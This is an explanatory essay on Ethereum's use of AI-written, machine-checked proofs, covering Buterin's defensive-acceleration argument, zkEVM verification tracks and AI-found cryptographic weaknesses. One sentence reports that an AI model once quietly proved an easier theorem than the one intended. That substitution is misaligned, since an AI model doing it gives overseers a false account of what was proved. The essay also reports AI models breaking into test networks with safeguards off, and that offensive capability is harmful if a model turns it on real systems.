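# Ethereum's Use of AI-Assisted Formal Verification as Defensive Acceleration

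## Ethereum, machine-checked proof and defensive acceleration

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that can also run programs. Thousands of computers around the world keep identical copies of it, and no company or government is in charge. Since 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of Ethereum's development, has paid for mathematical proofs about the code and cryptography planned for Ethereum. AI models now write many of these proofs, and a small conventional program checks them. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin regards this work as an example of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, his proposal to advance protective technologies faster than those that help attackers.

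### How Ethereum checks its blocks

Ethereum users hold a currency called ether and can place money under the control of small programs called smart contracts. Their transactions go into blocks, with a new block every twelve seconds. The rules for executing a transaction make up the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), in effect the design of an imaginary computer with its own instruction set. Validators, the nodes that vote on new blocks, each run every transaction again and compare results. The Ethereum Foundation's *Scaling Ethereum Without Compromise* calls this the "N-of-N" model. It is secure, but it limits the network to the speed of an ordinary validator's machine, and raising that limit would exclude anyone who cannot afford better hardware.

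Errors in this system cost money that is rarely recovered. *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (Buterin, 2026) gives the example of a smart contract that nobody can alter. If its code has a bug, North Korean hackers can empty it and the owners have no recourse. The Ethereum community did once change the rules to undo a large theft, in the "DAO fork" of 2016, but the dispute led some users to split off and continue with the old ledger.

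The Foundation wants validators to check a short cryptographic proof of each block instead of re-executing the block. Such a proof, called a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), shows that a computation was done correctly, and anyone can check it far faster than they could repeat the computation. A STARK is a similar proof that relies on hash functions, which reduce data to short fingerprints, and needs no secret setup beforehand. A zkVM is a system that runs a program and produces a SNARK or STARK of the run. The "zk" stands for "zero-knowledge" because some of these proofs can also hide their inputs, but Ethereum's blocks are public, and the proofs are useful here because they are quick to check.

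To prove a block, programmers take the part of Ethereum's software that checks blocks and compile it to RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions that most competing zkVMs are built for. The compiled program is called the guest program. A prover, usually a machine full of graphics cards, runs it on the block inside the zkVM and publishes a proof, so all the other machines only have to check the proof. Engineers call a zkVM used this way a zkEVM.

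Speed was the obstacle for years. Kadianakis reported in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (2025) that the time to prove a block had dropped from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and that zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under ten seconds on the target hardware. By October 2026 a Foundation engineer was proving blocks on Sepolia, one of Ethereum's test networks, in six to seven seconds with 16 graphics cards, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026). However, validators still re-execute every block. Under the Foundation's July 2025 plan, described in The Block's *Ethereum devs plan Layer 1 zkEVM rollout*, they will eventually check three independent proofs per block, though checking will be optional at first. Buterin expects the larger change after Hegota, an upgrade due in 2027, according to The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'*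 (2026).

Security then depends on soundness, which means that nobody can produce an accepted cryptographic proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Kadianakis warns that an attacker who can forge proofs can forge anything, from new coins to a rewritten ledger. The Foundation targets 128 bits of security, which means a forger would need roughly 2^128 steps. Many STARK-based systems reached their advertised security levels by assuming mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers disproved in 2025. A system advertised as having 100 bits might have had 80, which makes forgery about a million times easier. Programming errors can also break soundness. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* notes that when Ethereum relies on zkVMs, a zkVM bug that would previously have affected a single application will affect everyone on the chain.

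Even a perfectly sound zkVM does not protect against bugs in the guest program it runs. Suppose this program, P, takes an input x, consisting of a block and its accompanying data, and returns y. The cryptographic proof establishes only that P(x) = y. If P has a bug and accepts a block in which someone spends money they do not own, the prover can still make a valid proof that P accepted it.

Closing the gap requires a mathematical proof. Let S stand for Ethereum's rules, written out precisely. A mathematician or an AI model can try to prove that P(x) = S(x) for every possible x. This is done once, before anyone runs the program, whereas the prover must generate a new cryptographic proof for each block. A validator with both proofs can conclude that y = S(x), so the answer is the one Ethereum's rules require. The cryptographic proof alone shows only that y = P(x), and the validator would have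 to trust that P follows the rules.

### Proving that a program is correct

Programmers usually look for bugs by testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs, and by auditing, in which outside experts read the code. Neither method can prove that a program has no bugs. The EVM's addition instruction takes two 256-bit numbers, so it has 2^512 possible inputs, a number with 155 digits, and a billion tests would cover practically none of them. *Formal Verification for Hardware Security* (Yan, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs "but is hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". An auditor can reason about cases that nobody ran and may notice that the whole design is a bad idea, but the audit's conclusions still depend on the auditor's judgement.

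Formal verification means proving, in a form a computer can check, that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the program should do. IEEE's *Formal verification* notes that the guarantee holds only within the assumptions of the formal model. In AI-assisted formal verification, an AI model writes the proof, and often the code as well, while conventional software checks the proof.

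Much of Ethereum's work uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check. Buterin introduces it with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. Every third number is even and the rest are odd. This can be proved by induction, using blocks of three numbers. The first block, 1, 1, 2, is odd, odd, even. If one block follows this pattern, the next does too. Its first number is the sum of an even and an odd number, so it is odd. Its second adds that odd number to the even one before it, so it is also odd. Its third is the sum of two odd numbers, so it is even. Since the first block follows the pattern, every block does.

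In Lean the same argument can look like this:

```lean
def F : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 1
  | m + 2 => F m + F (m + 1)

theorem third_even (b : Nat) :
    F (3*b + 1) % 2 = 1 ∧
    F (3*b + 2) % 2 = 1 ∧
    F (3*b + 3) % 2 = 0 := by
  induction b with
  | zero => decide
  | succ b ih =>
    have h4 : F (3*b + 4) = F (3*b + 2) + F (3*b + 3) := rfl
    have h5 : F (3*b + 5) = F (3*b + 3) + F (3*b + 4) := rfl
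    have h6 : F (3*b + 6) = F (3*b + 4) + F (3*b + 5) := rfl
    show F (3*b + 4) % 2 = 1 ∧ F (3*b + 5) % 2 = 1 ∧ F (3*b + 6) % 2 = 0
    omega
```

The first four lines define the program, a function F that gives the Fibonacci number at any position. The lines from `theorem` to `:=` are the specification, which is that for every whole number b, the three numbers in block b leave remainders of 1, 1 and 0 when divided by 2. Everything after `by` is the proof. `decide` proves the first block by calculation, the three `have` lines express each number in the next block in terms of earlier ones, and `omega`, an automatic routine for whole-number arithmetic, proves which of those numbers are odd and which are even.

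Users don't have to trust `omega`, because it produces a fully detailed proof and Lean's kernel, the small core of the system, checks every step. If the last 0 in the theorem were changed to a 1, the statement would be false and Lean would reject any attempted proof.

A machine-checked proof still depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. For a program written in Lean, this includes the kernel, the compiler, the runtime (the support code that works alongside the finished program) and the hardware. Bugs in these components are a practical worry. The blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with many malformed inputs. The verified code held up, but the tests exposed a buffer overflow, a classic security hole, in Lean's runtime.

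The specification must also be trusted, as the Fibonacci example shows. Suppose the programmer mistypes the third line as `| 1 => 3`. The sequence becomes 3, 3, 6, 9, 15, 24, which is not the Fibonacci sequence but still follows the pattern odd, odd, even. The kernel accepts the same proof unchanged. The theorem is still true, but it does not cover the programmer's error. Lecture notes from MIT call this "specification risk" and leave it to the human, since Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is what its author meant.

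Machine-checked proofs have existed for nearly sixty years, but for most of that time few programmers used them. Buterin attributes this to the labour involved. A step that any reader would accept without explanation may have to explicitly cite a law with an obscure name, and real programs need thousands of such steps. Park, who writes a tutorial series on verifying financial contracts in Lean, recalls that sizeable projects used to take several person-years. That much work was perhaps justified for an aircraft controller, but rarely for software that changes every few months.

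Language models are unusually well suited to writing machine-checked proofs, because their characteristic fault, the plausible mistake, does little harm there. If a model produces a thousand wrong proofs before a right one, the kernel rejects the wrong ones without human supervision, and only computing time is lost. The person in charge still has to read the final statement to confirm that the model proved the intended theorem. Buterin found that a model he was using had once substituted an easier one.

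A presentation by the developers of Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a smart-contract language. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that checks which code may change which data. The result ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. The work would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI, so it was about four times as fast, if the estimate is right. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas, one of which, on how to reason about function calls, took two days. Park saw an experiment that had needed repeated manual help succeed without it six months later.

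Cryptographic proofs will be a harder test of AI-assisted formal verification than proofs about Fibonacci numbers. The security proofs behind SNARKs are "long, probabilistic, and intricate", according to Lean's *ArkLib*, a page about a Lean library for verifying them.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed d/acc in November 2023, in an essay on techno-optimism. The name plays on e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", a movement then gaining followers online that wants technological progress in general to go faster. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, summarises the idea as building technologies that shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks the two aims belong together because people can govern themselves where defence is easy, as in mountainous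 Switzerland, but end up fighting one another until the strongest rules where it is hard.

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is related to an older idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "differential technological development", which is the policy of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. *Beyond Defensive Technology* treats d/acc as a variant that emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down offence.

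Buterin shares much of the e/acc enthusiasm and thinks that delaying useful technology leads to deaths. But he objects to speeding everything up in a world where attack is easier than defence, because this leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as everyone's protector and then staying in power permanently. He thinks strong central control is no better, because the danger often comes from the centre.

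He argues against simply slowing down, saying that growth has done people enormous good and that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a time, citing nuclear non-proliferation as an example.

AI safety researchers replied that there might be no time to build these defences. If human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, someone would have to slow the dangerous work as well. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received. In response, he favoured legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies authorised them every week. D/acc therefore does not rule out a pause, but Buterin regards a pause as a stopgap, because whatever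 takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and the defences have to be ready by then.

The 2023 essay sorts those defences into four areas. Two are physical: sturdy infrastructure and protection against disease. The other two concern information, and Buterin separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Misinformation is disputed, so it falls under "info-defence", while breaking into somebody's wallet is clearly an attack and falls under cyber-defence. In 2025 he matched these areas to the ways an AI might seize power, with cyber-defence protecting against an AI that hacks our computers. He also listed formal verification among the technologies that would both make Ethereum safer and leave society less exposed to cyberattacks, possibly from a superintelligent AI.

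Machine-checked proof fits the idea of defensive acceleration rather well. An attacker gains almost nothing from a proof that someone else's program is free of a certain bug. Anyone can run the kernel on the proof on their own computer, so users who can read the specification do not have to take the word of a company or an official auditor.

Buterin had connected the method with AI a year earlier. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin eyes AI to help tackle Ethereum’s 'biggest technical risk'* (2024) reported that he wrote on X on 19 February 2024 that he was excited about "AI-assisted formal verification of code and bug finding", because "Right now, Ethereum's biggest technical risk probably is bugs in code". Automated bug finding helps whoever finds the bug first, who may be an attacker, whereas a proof mostly helps the people who depend on the program. Formal verification was also the less established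 of the two in Ethereum. That November, in *Formal Verification in the Ethereum Protocol*, a panel at the developer conference Devcon, Pearce, Konnov and colleagues (2024) started from Buterin's remark and acknowledged that the technique had "yet to see wide adoption".

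## Buterin's argument that AI-assisted proof favours defenders

Buterin made his fullest case for AI-assisted formal verification in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, the 18 May 2026 essay that contains the Fibonacci example. He was answering a pessimism that had spread as AI models became good at finding bugs. In the X post announcing the essay, which EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* reproduces, he summed up the opposing view as the claim that "secure code (and hence trustless anything) will be impossible". In blockchain jargon, a "trustless" system is one whose users need not trust any person or company.

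Buterin does not number his premises, but the argument comes down to these:

1. AI makes it cheap for attackers to find flaws in software.
2. Defenders can win without outspending attackers, because a program has a finite number of defects and a proof covers every input.
3. A small, proved "secure core" can protect the less reliable software around it.

Buterin concludes that AI bug finding is a serious but temporary problem, and that defenders will end up better off than they were before it.

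Buterin never mentions d/acc in the May 2026 essay, although he had explicitly counted formal verification among its technologies in 2025. Reading the essay as an argument for d/acc is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. Buterin writes in it that if defenders lose their advantage online, security can come only from economies of scale and from hunting attackers around the world, which leaves a choice between domination and destruction. He made much the same complaint in 2023 about any world where attack is easier than defence.

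### Premise 1: AI makes flaws cheap to find

In May Buterin worried about what a model like Claude Mythos, from the AI company Anthropic, would be able to do in two years' time, but the danger may be closer than that. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the small, weakly defended network. In December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was 168 dollars.

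The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no defenders were working on the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. But even if a real target cost a hundred times as much, the total would be 16,800 dollars, which is very little to spend on attacking a contract that holds millions.

Reports of actual attacks are less alarming. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack, and the Centre thought good security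 practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

So most attackers seem to be using AI to exploit weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix. A company in that position should install its updates before it considers formal verification. The Centre's statement does not refute the premise, because the Centre could describe only the attacks it had noticed, and cheap open models are probably weaker than the ones the institute tested. Undiscovered flaws also matter more on Ethereum than in an ordinary company. Good practice largely means patching, monitoring and restoring from backups, but nobody can patch an unalterable contract or restore stolen ether from a backup.

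### Premise 2: Defenders do not have to outspend attackers

One of the writers Buterin quotes says defenders must spend more tokens hardening a system than attackers spend breaking it. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text. If that writer is right, security depends on who has the larger budget, and a volunteer project that guards billions of dollars is at risk. Others want to abandon open source so that attackers' models have no published code to search.

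Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is much more hopeful. In a post that Buterin cites in support, it argues that defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all, though a team may have to put other work aside for a while to do it. Mozilla expects defenders to win by searching for bugs, and Buterin points out that its post never uses the word "formal" or "verification".

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each round of AI searching has a 50% chance of finding each remaining flaw. After ten rounds of searching and fixing, the expected number left is 100/2^10, or about 0.1. An attacker who later spends a thousand times as much will usually find nothing, so the defender only needs enough money for ten rounds, whatever the attacker's budget.

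Some flaws are much harder to find. If each round has a one in a thousand chance of finding a flaw, a defender who runs ten rounds will miss it about 99% of the time, while an attacker who can pay for 5,000 rounds will find it about 99% of the time. The spending objection is correct for flaws like this. Mozilla's point that the number of flaws is finite offers little reassurance, because nobody knows when the last one has been fixed.

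A proof removes every flaw that the specification rules out, whether easy or hard to find, so no amount of searching will give an attacker an input that makes the program violate the proved property. The work of proving depends on the program and the property, not on the attacker's budget, and this is the main advantage of proof over search. Attackers will turn to whatever the proof leaves out, such as unproved components and mistakes in the specification, and researchers have found bugs in verified software in both places.

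The number of defects is also finite only at a given moment, because programmers keep writing code. Buterin concedes that AI will by default produce a lot of hasty code and that the number of bugs will rise. He accepts this where the bugs are minor, since software with small faults is often better than no software. For more serious bugs, he thinks AI-assisted proof speeds up a decades-long decline in vulnerabilities, which he credits to better testing, sandboxing, audited libraries and languages that rule out whole classes of error.

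Buterin recommends formal verification where the goal is much simpler than the code that achieves it. A STARK is a good candidate because the software is very complicated but its main security property fits in a sentence. Consensus, the process by which Ethereum's nodes agree on one ledger even if some of them cheat, is a worse candidate because it is difficult to write down every property it should have. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because consensus bugs have been so common.

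Hiding the code would make flaws harder for attackers to find but would not remove them, and users would have to trust the owner's word. Secrecy is hardly an option for Ethereum, because thousands of strangers run its software and the compiled code of every smart contract is on the public ledger. It also hinders proof, since users need the program to confirm that a theorem is about the one they run.

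### Premise 3: A small core can protect everything else

If bugs become more common, someone has to decide where they are unacceptable. Buterin expects software to divide into a secure core and unreliable edges. The edges run in sandboxes, restricted environments that give each program only the permissions it needs. A bug in a sandboxed game might let an attacker ruin the game but not reach the player's money, as long as the sandbox works. The code that enforces the sandbox is therefore part of the core, and if the core fails, the rest of the system fails too.

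Buterin's examples of secure cores are the kernel of an operating system (or part of it), Ethereum, hardware for computations that do not have to be fast, and the systems that run internet-connected devices. He wants these cores to stay small or even shrink, and would use the extra capacity that AI provides to make them safer.

Faults in the core can be hard to detect. Bankless reported that Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions, had patched a bug that could have let someone create counterfeit coins, but could not prove that nobody had done so. Buterin has the same fear about cryptographic proof systems in general, where a thief might take money without anyone knowing how or when.

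A theft tested the premise in April 2026, a month before the essay appeared. Thieves took 292 million dollars from KelpDAO, a service that issues a tradable token to people who deposit ether. Runtime Verification analysed the theft and found no bug in the contracts. The company sells formal verification, so it had no commercial reason to overlook one. The thieves had compromised an off-chain signer, a computer outside the blockchain whose digital signature the contracts relied on. Even a correct proof that the contracts met their specification would not have prevented the theft.

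One possible reply is that the signer was always part of the core. Bankless counts wallets and bridges (systems that move assets between blockchains) as part of the core, along with consensus, token accounting, virtual machines, compilers and the circuits behind cryptographic proofs. This preserves the premise, but the core then includes servers, secret keys and the people who look after them, so it is no longer small. Lean also cannot prove that an employee will never open a malicious attachment.

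It would be better to give the signer less power. A contract's developers could specify that no single key can release more than a fixed amount in a day, and prove that this limit holds for every possible sequence of transactions, including those sent by a thief with a valid key. The thief could still steal one day's limit, but not 292 million dollars. This applies Buterin's own rule about minimal permissions to a signer. However, somebody has to think of the property before the theft, because the kernel only checks proofs.

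Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* acknowledges that most exploits, like KelpDAO's, begin off-chain. It assumes that failures in code caused 15 to 20% of 2025's losses of around 3.5 billion dollars, which would be 525 to 700 million dollars. Nethermind does formal verification itself, so a low estimate does not serve its interests.

Past losses are a poor guide to the risks facing Ethereum's core, however, because a failure there could affect every user at once. Nethermind would concentrate on components whose failure would be catastrophic. It regards virtual machines and circuits as the clearest candidates for proof, since their boundaries are explicit and their specifications change relatively little. The argument's premise is most convincing for these parts of Ethereum and much less so for the businesses built on top.

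### Buterin's later statements on the roadmap

In the May essay, formal verification was one good technology among several. By August Buterin was making a much stronger claim, that Ethereum's new roadmap would be safe only with formal verification. Ethereum was now planning to depend on the method he had recommended. In September he nonetheless rejected the idea that AI hacking meant doom for cybersecurity and cryptocurrency, as Singh (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*.

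The Lean Ethereum roadmap is a multiyear upgrade that aims to make the network leaner and use cryptographic proofs more widely. Buterin told Moneycontrol on 4 November that, by the standards of five years earlier, the work might have taken 20 years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Speed Upgrade Work* (2026). He also said that formal verification could help developers judge whether code and algorithms were safe.

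The May argument mostly compares a program that has a proof with the same program without one, and in that comparison the proof can only help. The roadmap, however, has Ethereum adopt more complicated machinery on the expectation that proofs will make it safe. If the proofs arrive late or cover too little, the added complexity could outweigh what defenders gain from easier proof and leave Ethereum less secure than it is with the simpler method of re-executing every block.

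### When the cryptography itself weakens

Proofs about cryptographic software usually rest on an assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, and in late 2026 AI began to threaten those assumptions. One of Buterin's own examples shows what is at stake. It concerns X3DH, a method designed for the Signal messenger by which two people agree on a secret key. A team has proved in Lean that for any eavesdropper A there is an attacker B such that

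advantage of A against X3DH ≤ advantage of B against DDH.

"Advantage" measures how much better an attacker does than someone who guesses at random. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) problem is to distinguish a certain combination of two secret numbers from random noise, given only disguised versions of those numbers. If DDH is hard, the right-hand side is close to zero and so is the left. If somebody finds a fast way to solve DDH, the right-hand side can be large and the inequality no longer guarantees that the left is small, even though the theorem would still be true and Lean would still accept the proof.

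Buterin's first warning of the autumn was about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Many of the replacements for today's cryptography that are designed to withstand quantum computers rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. On 8 October he wrote that AI-assisted mathematics might find weaknesses that people had missed, as Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. He advised developers to prepare, but told ether holders not to rush their money into new wallets.

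On 2 December, US agencies announced, without naming the algorithms, that American AI companies had reported weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. The same day, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that AI could expose weaknesses in blockchain cryptography within months, without a quantum computer, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026). Three days later, a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, were unaffected.

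The Ethereum Foundation reacted on 6 December by declaring that BN254, an elliptic curve used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash, was insecure. In elliptic-curve cryptography, multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number should be infeasible. The Foundation considered BN254 vulnerable to today's computers and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money, but said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe, according to Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*.

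Buterin was more worried about Ethereum itself, whose validators sign with another curve, BLS12-381. He described that curve the same day as "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". In *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe*, Halvorsen (2026) notes that Buterin was relying on unverified rumours, since the details remain secret. Nine Bitcoin developers had said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack.

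The episode partly supports d/acc, because defensive researchers found the weaknesses first, as far as anyone knows, and gave people time to change their systems. But it is also awkward for d/acc, because that outcome depended on how two companies and one government behaved. Ethereum was founded so that people would not have to trust such bodies, yet it had to revise its plans on hearsay.

According to Halvorsen, Buterin's response is to rework the roadmap around hash functions. This suits formal verification because it leaves fewer assumptions. The main property of a STARK, as Buterin states it, is that either P(x) = y or someone has broken the hash function. A proof can establish that for the whole system, but the strength of the hash function remains an assumption. People trust the hash function because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, the same reason Anthropic gives for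 trusting cryptography generally, but AI models are about to make many more attempts.

EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026) reported on 7 December that Buterin expects one severe disruption followed by stronger standards, not an endless series of failures. He thinks AI is unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, and that developers can often restore the lost security margin with longer keys, though this makes the algorithms slower. Longer keys can offset an attack that makes the problem a million times easier, but not a method that stays fast however long the key is, and no proof about the code can rule out such a method.

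The move to hash functions will require new signature software, which will need its own proofs. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reported that Ethereum had not chosen a replacement for the validators' signatures or set a deadline.

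## What the Verified zkEVM project sets out to prove

Anyone who can forge a zkEVM proof can create tokens or rewrite balances, and validators that no longer re-execute blocks will have no way to notice. zkVMs have already had serious flaws. According to *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026), RISC Zero, one of the best-known zkVMs, mishandled some RISC-V instructions in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, and its developers fixed the problem in 2.1.0. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* describes an exploit in SP1, Succinct's zkVM, that required combining two separate bugs.

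The Foundation's response is the zkEVM Formal Verification Project, or Verified zkEVM, which the researcher Alexander Hicks oversees. Its stated goal is "bug-free zkEVMs". The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* puts the budget at 20 million dollars. In its original call for proposals, *zkEVM Formal Verification Project*, the Foundation planned to start reviewing applications on 16 September 2024 and to run the project for 18 to 24 months. It later set the end date as the end of 2026. Most of the known spending goes to grants for companies, universities and individuals, who have to work in the open. The Foundation sometimes funds several teams to try different approaches to the same problem, and it does not ask zkVM developers to freeze their code in the meantime.

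Suppose a validator accepts a cryptographic proof that the guest program P, run on block x, returned y. As before, S(x) is the answer that Ethereum's rules require. Three claims together give y = S(x), and the project has a track for each:

- Cryptography track: if the validator accepts the proof, there is a record of a run that satisfies the zkVM's constraints, which are equations meant to describe a RISC-V processor.
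- RISC-V zkVM track: any record that satisfies the constraints is a correct RISC-V run, so P(x) = y.
- EVM track: P follows Ethereum's rules, so P(x) = S(x).

An attacker needs only one of these claims to be false.

### Constraints that match the processor

A zkVM records a program's run in a table called the execution trace, with one row for each instruction. The constraints are polynomial equations that the numbers in the table must satisfy. They use finite-field arithmetic, in which every calculation is done modulo a prime p. A processor's registers instead hold a fixed number of bits and wrap around when they overflow. Engineers must therefore rebuild each processor operation out of field operations, and *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) notes that the constraints can silently depart from RISC-V in each reconstruction.

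A simplified example shows how. To add two bytes a and b, a zkVM might use the constraint

a + b = c + 256k,

where the result c must be between 0 and 255 and the carry k must be 0 or 1. For 200 + 100, the only solution is c = 44 and k = 1, which is what a processor would return. Now suppose the engineer forgets to require that k is 0 or 1. A dishonest prover can pick any c and solve for k, because division by 256 always works modulo p. To claim that 2 + 3 = 200, the prover sets k = (5 − 200)/256 modulo p. Every remaining constraint holds, so the cryptographic proof is valid. If c is an account balance, its owner has just turned 5 coins into 200.

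To rule this out, someone has to prove that the constraints allow only the results RISC-V allows. The official RISC-V specification is written in Sail, a language for describing processors. The University of Cambridge, Galois and Lindy Labs received a grant to build a tool that translates Sail into Lean, so that everyone can compare their zkVM with the official specification rather than their own reading of it. The translation tool becomes part of the trusted computing base.

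Other grants fund work to put the constraints into a form suitable for proof. Veridise is developing LLZK, a common intermediate language for constraints, so that one analysis tool can serve zkVMs written in different languages. zkSecurity is building Clean, which lets engineers write constraints directly in Lean, next to the proofs about them. Galois is working on constraints in the style of Jolt, a zkVM that looks up many results in tables instead of calculating them.

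The best-documented result concerns SP1 Hypercube, the current version of SP1. In October 2025 Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced that Succinct and Nethermind had verified its "entire core" in Lean, covering 62 instructions. For addition, the theorem has roughly this form: if a row of the table satisfies the constraints and matches the machine's current state s, then

state after the official ADD, starting from s = state after SP1's ADD, starting from s.

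Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. These covered 40 of Nethermind's 41 arithmetic and logic instructions and 11 of Succinct's 21 jump and memory instructions. Three instructions had no theorem. The theorems for six instructions that load data from memory relied on `sorry`, which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Four of these theorems also compared SP1 with the wrong instruction, one that loads a single byte.

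Because of a copying error, the theorem for SLTI, an instruction that compares two numbers, assumed that the same cell of the table was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof even though it covered no possible run. The theorem was therefore no evidence that SP1's constraints for SLTI were correct, though they turned out to be.

Ordinary testing found a bug in how SP1 handled JALR, a jump instruction. SP1 skipped the step that sets the last bit of the target address to zero. The theorem about JALR did not expose the bug because it assumed that the address was already a multiple of four. The bug could not make a validator accept a false result, but it made the prover crash, so an attacker who could trigger it might stop provers from proving a block. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0. The SP1 theorems cover only soundness, so they do not show that a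 prover can always produce a proof of a correct run.

Even 62 complete theorems would not establish P(x) = y, because each covers one instruction. Proving a whole run also requires memory consistency, meaning that each read returns the value last stored at that location. Without that, a dishonest prover could store a balance of 5 and read back 500. Succinct had listed memory consistency as unproved, along with the machinery that connects the separate tables. It later claimed "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" in *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, but that was too strong by Gunton's count. A newer project, SP1 Lean, describes SP1's constraints in Clean and again compares them with the Sail specification.

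Hicks is nevertheless confident about this track. In Veridise's *Ethereum’s zkEVM Formal Verification Project* (2025), he says that proofs about RISC-V constraints used to take many months or cost several hundred thousand dollars, and that one expert could now do them in about ten weeks. He is less happy about precompiles, extra sets of constraints that speed up common operations such as hashing. There could be 60 to 100 of them, each needing its own proof, and he calls them "a bit like a performance bandaid". In February, Certora (2026) announced a grant to verify precompiles that a compiler generates automatically, which would avoid much of that labour.

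### A guest program that follows Ethereum's rules

A bug in the guest program can do damage even if it does not directly involve money. Ethereum charges for each instruction in units called gas and limits the gas in a block. If the guest program undercharges for a slow instruction, an attacker can fill a block with more work than the limit should allow. Validators that re-execute the block would reject it, but those that check proofs would accept it, and the network could split. Hicks told Veridise that gas accounting was "a bit of a mess to formalize".

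Runtime Verification has a grant to compare revm, the EVM already in use inside the Ethereum client Reth, with KEVM, a formal model of the EVM. The comparison uses revm as compiled to RISC-V, so it would also catch errors that the compiler introduces. However, the zkVMs do not all compile to the same RISC-V instructions, so a proof for one zkVM may not apply to the same client in another. Hicks said in November 2025 that proofs already showed most EVM instructions to be equivalent in revm and KEVM.

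KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Aarhus University are working towards a program that is correct by construction. KTH is writing an EVM specification in Rocq, another proof assistant, and Aarhus is developing ways to compile programs with a proof that the compiler preserved their meaning. This would avoid reverse-engineering somebody else's optimised code. The result would still have to be fast enough to prove a block every twelve seconds.

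All of these teams need a precise S, and testing is the best available evidence that they have written it correctly. Nethermind's Lean model of the EVM passed 22,330 of the 22,332 tests for Cancun, the version of the rules that Ethereum adopted in 2024. That is strong evidence for a specification, but a mistake in a case that no test covers would carry over into every proof based on the model.

### A sound proof system

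The remaining track concerns the cryptography. Let π be a cryptographic proof that program P, given x, returns y. Together with correct constraints, the central claim that ArkLib is meant to establish is

Verify(P, x, y, π) = accept ⇒ P(x) = y, unless someone has broken the hash function.

The word "unless" also covers a small chance that the validator is fooled. An attacker can always guess, so the theorem has to give a number ε and show that the chance of fooling the validator is at most ε.

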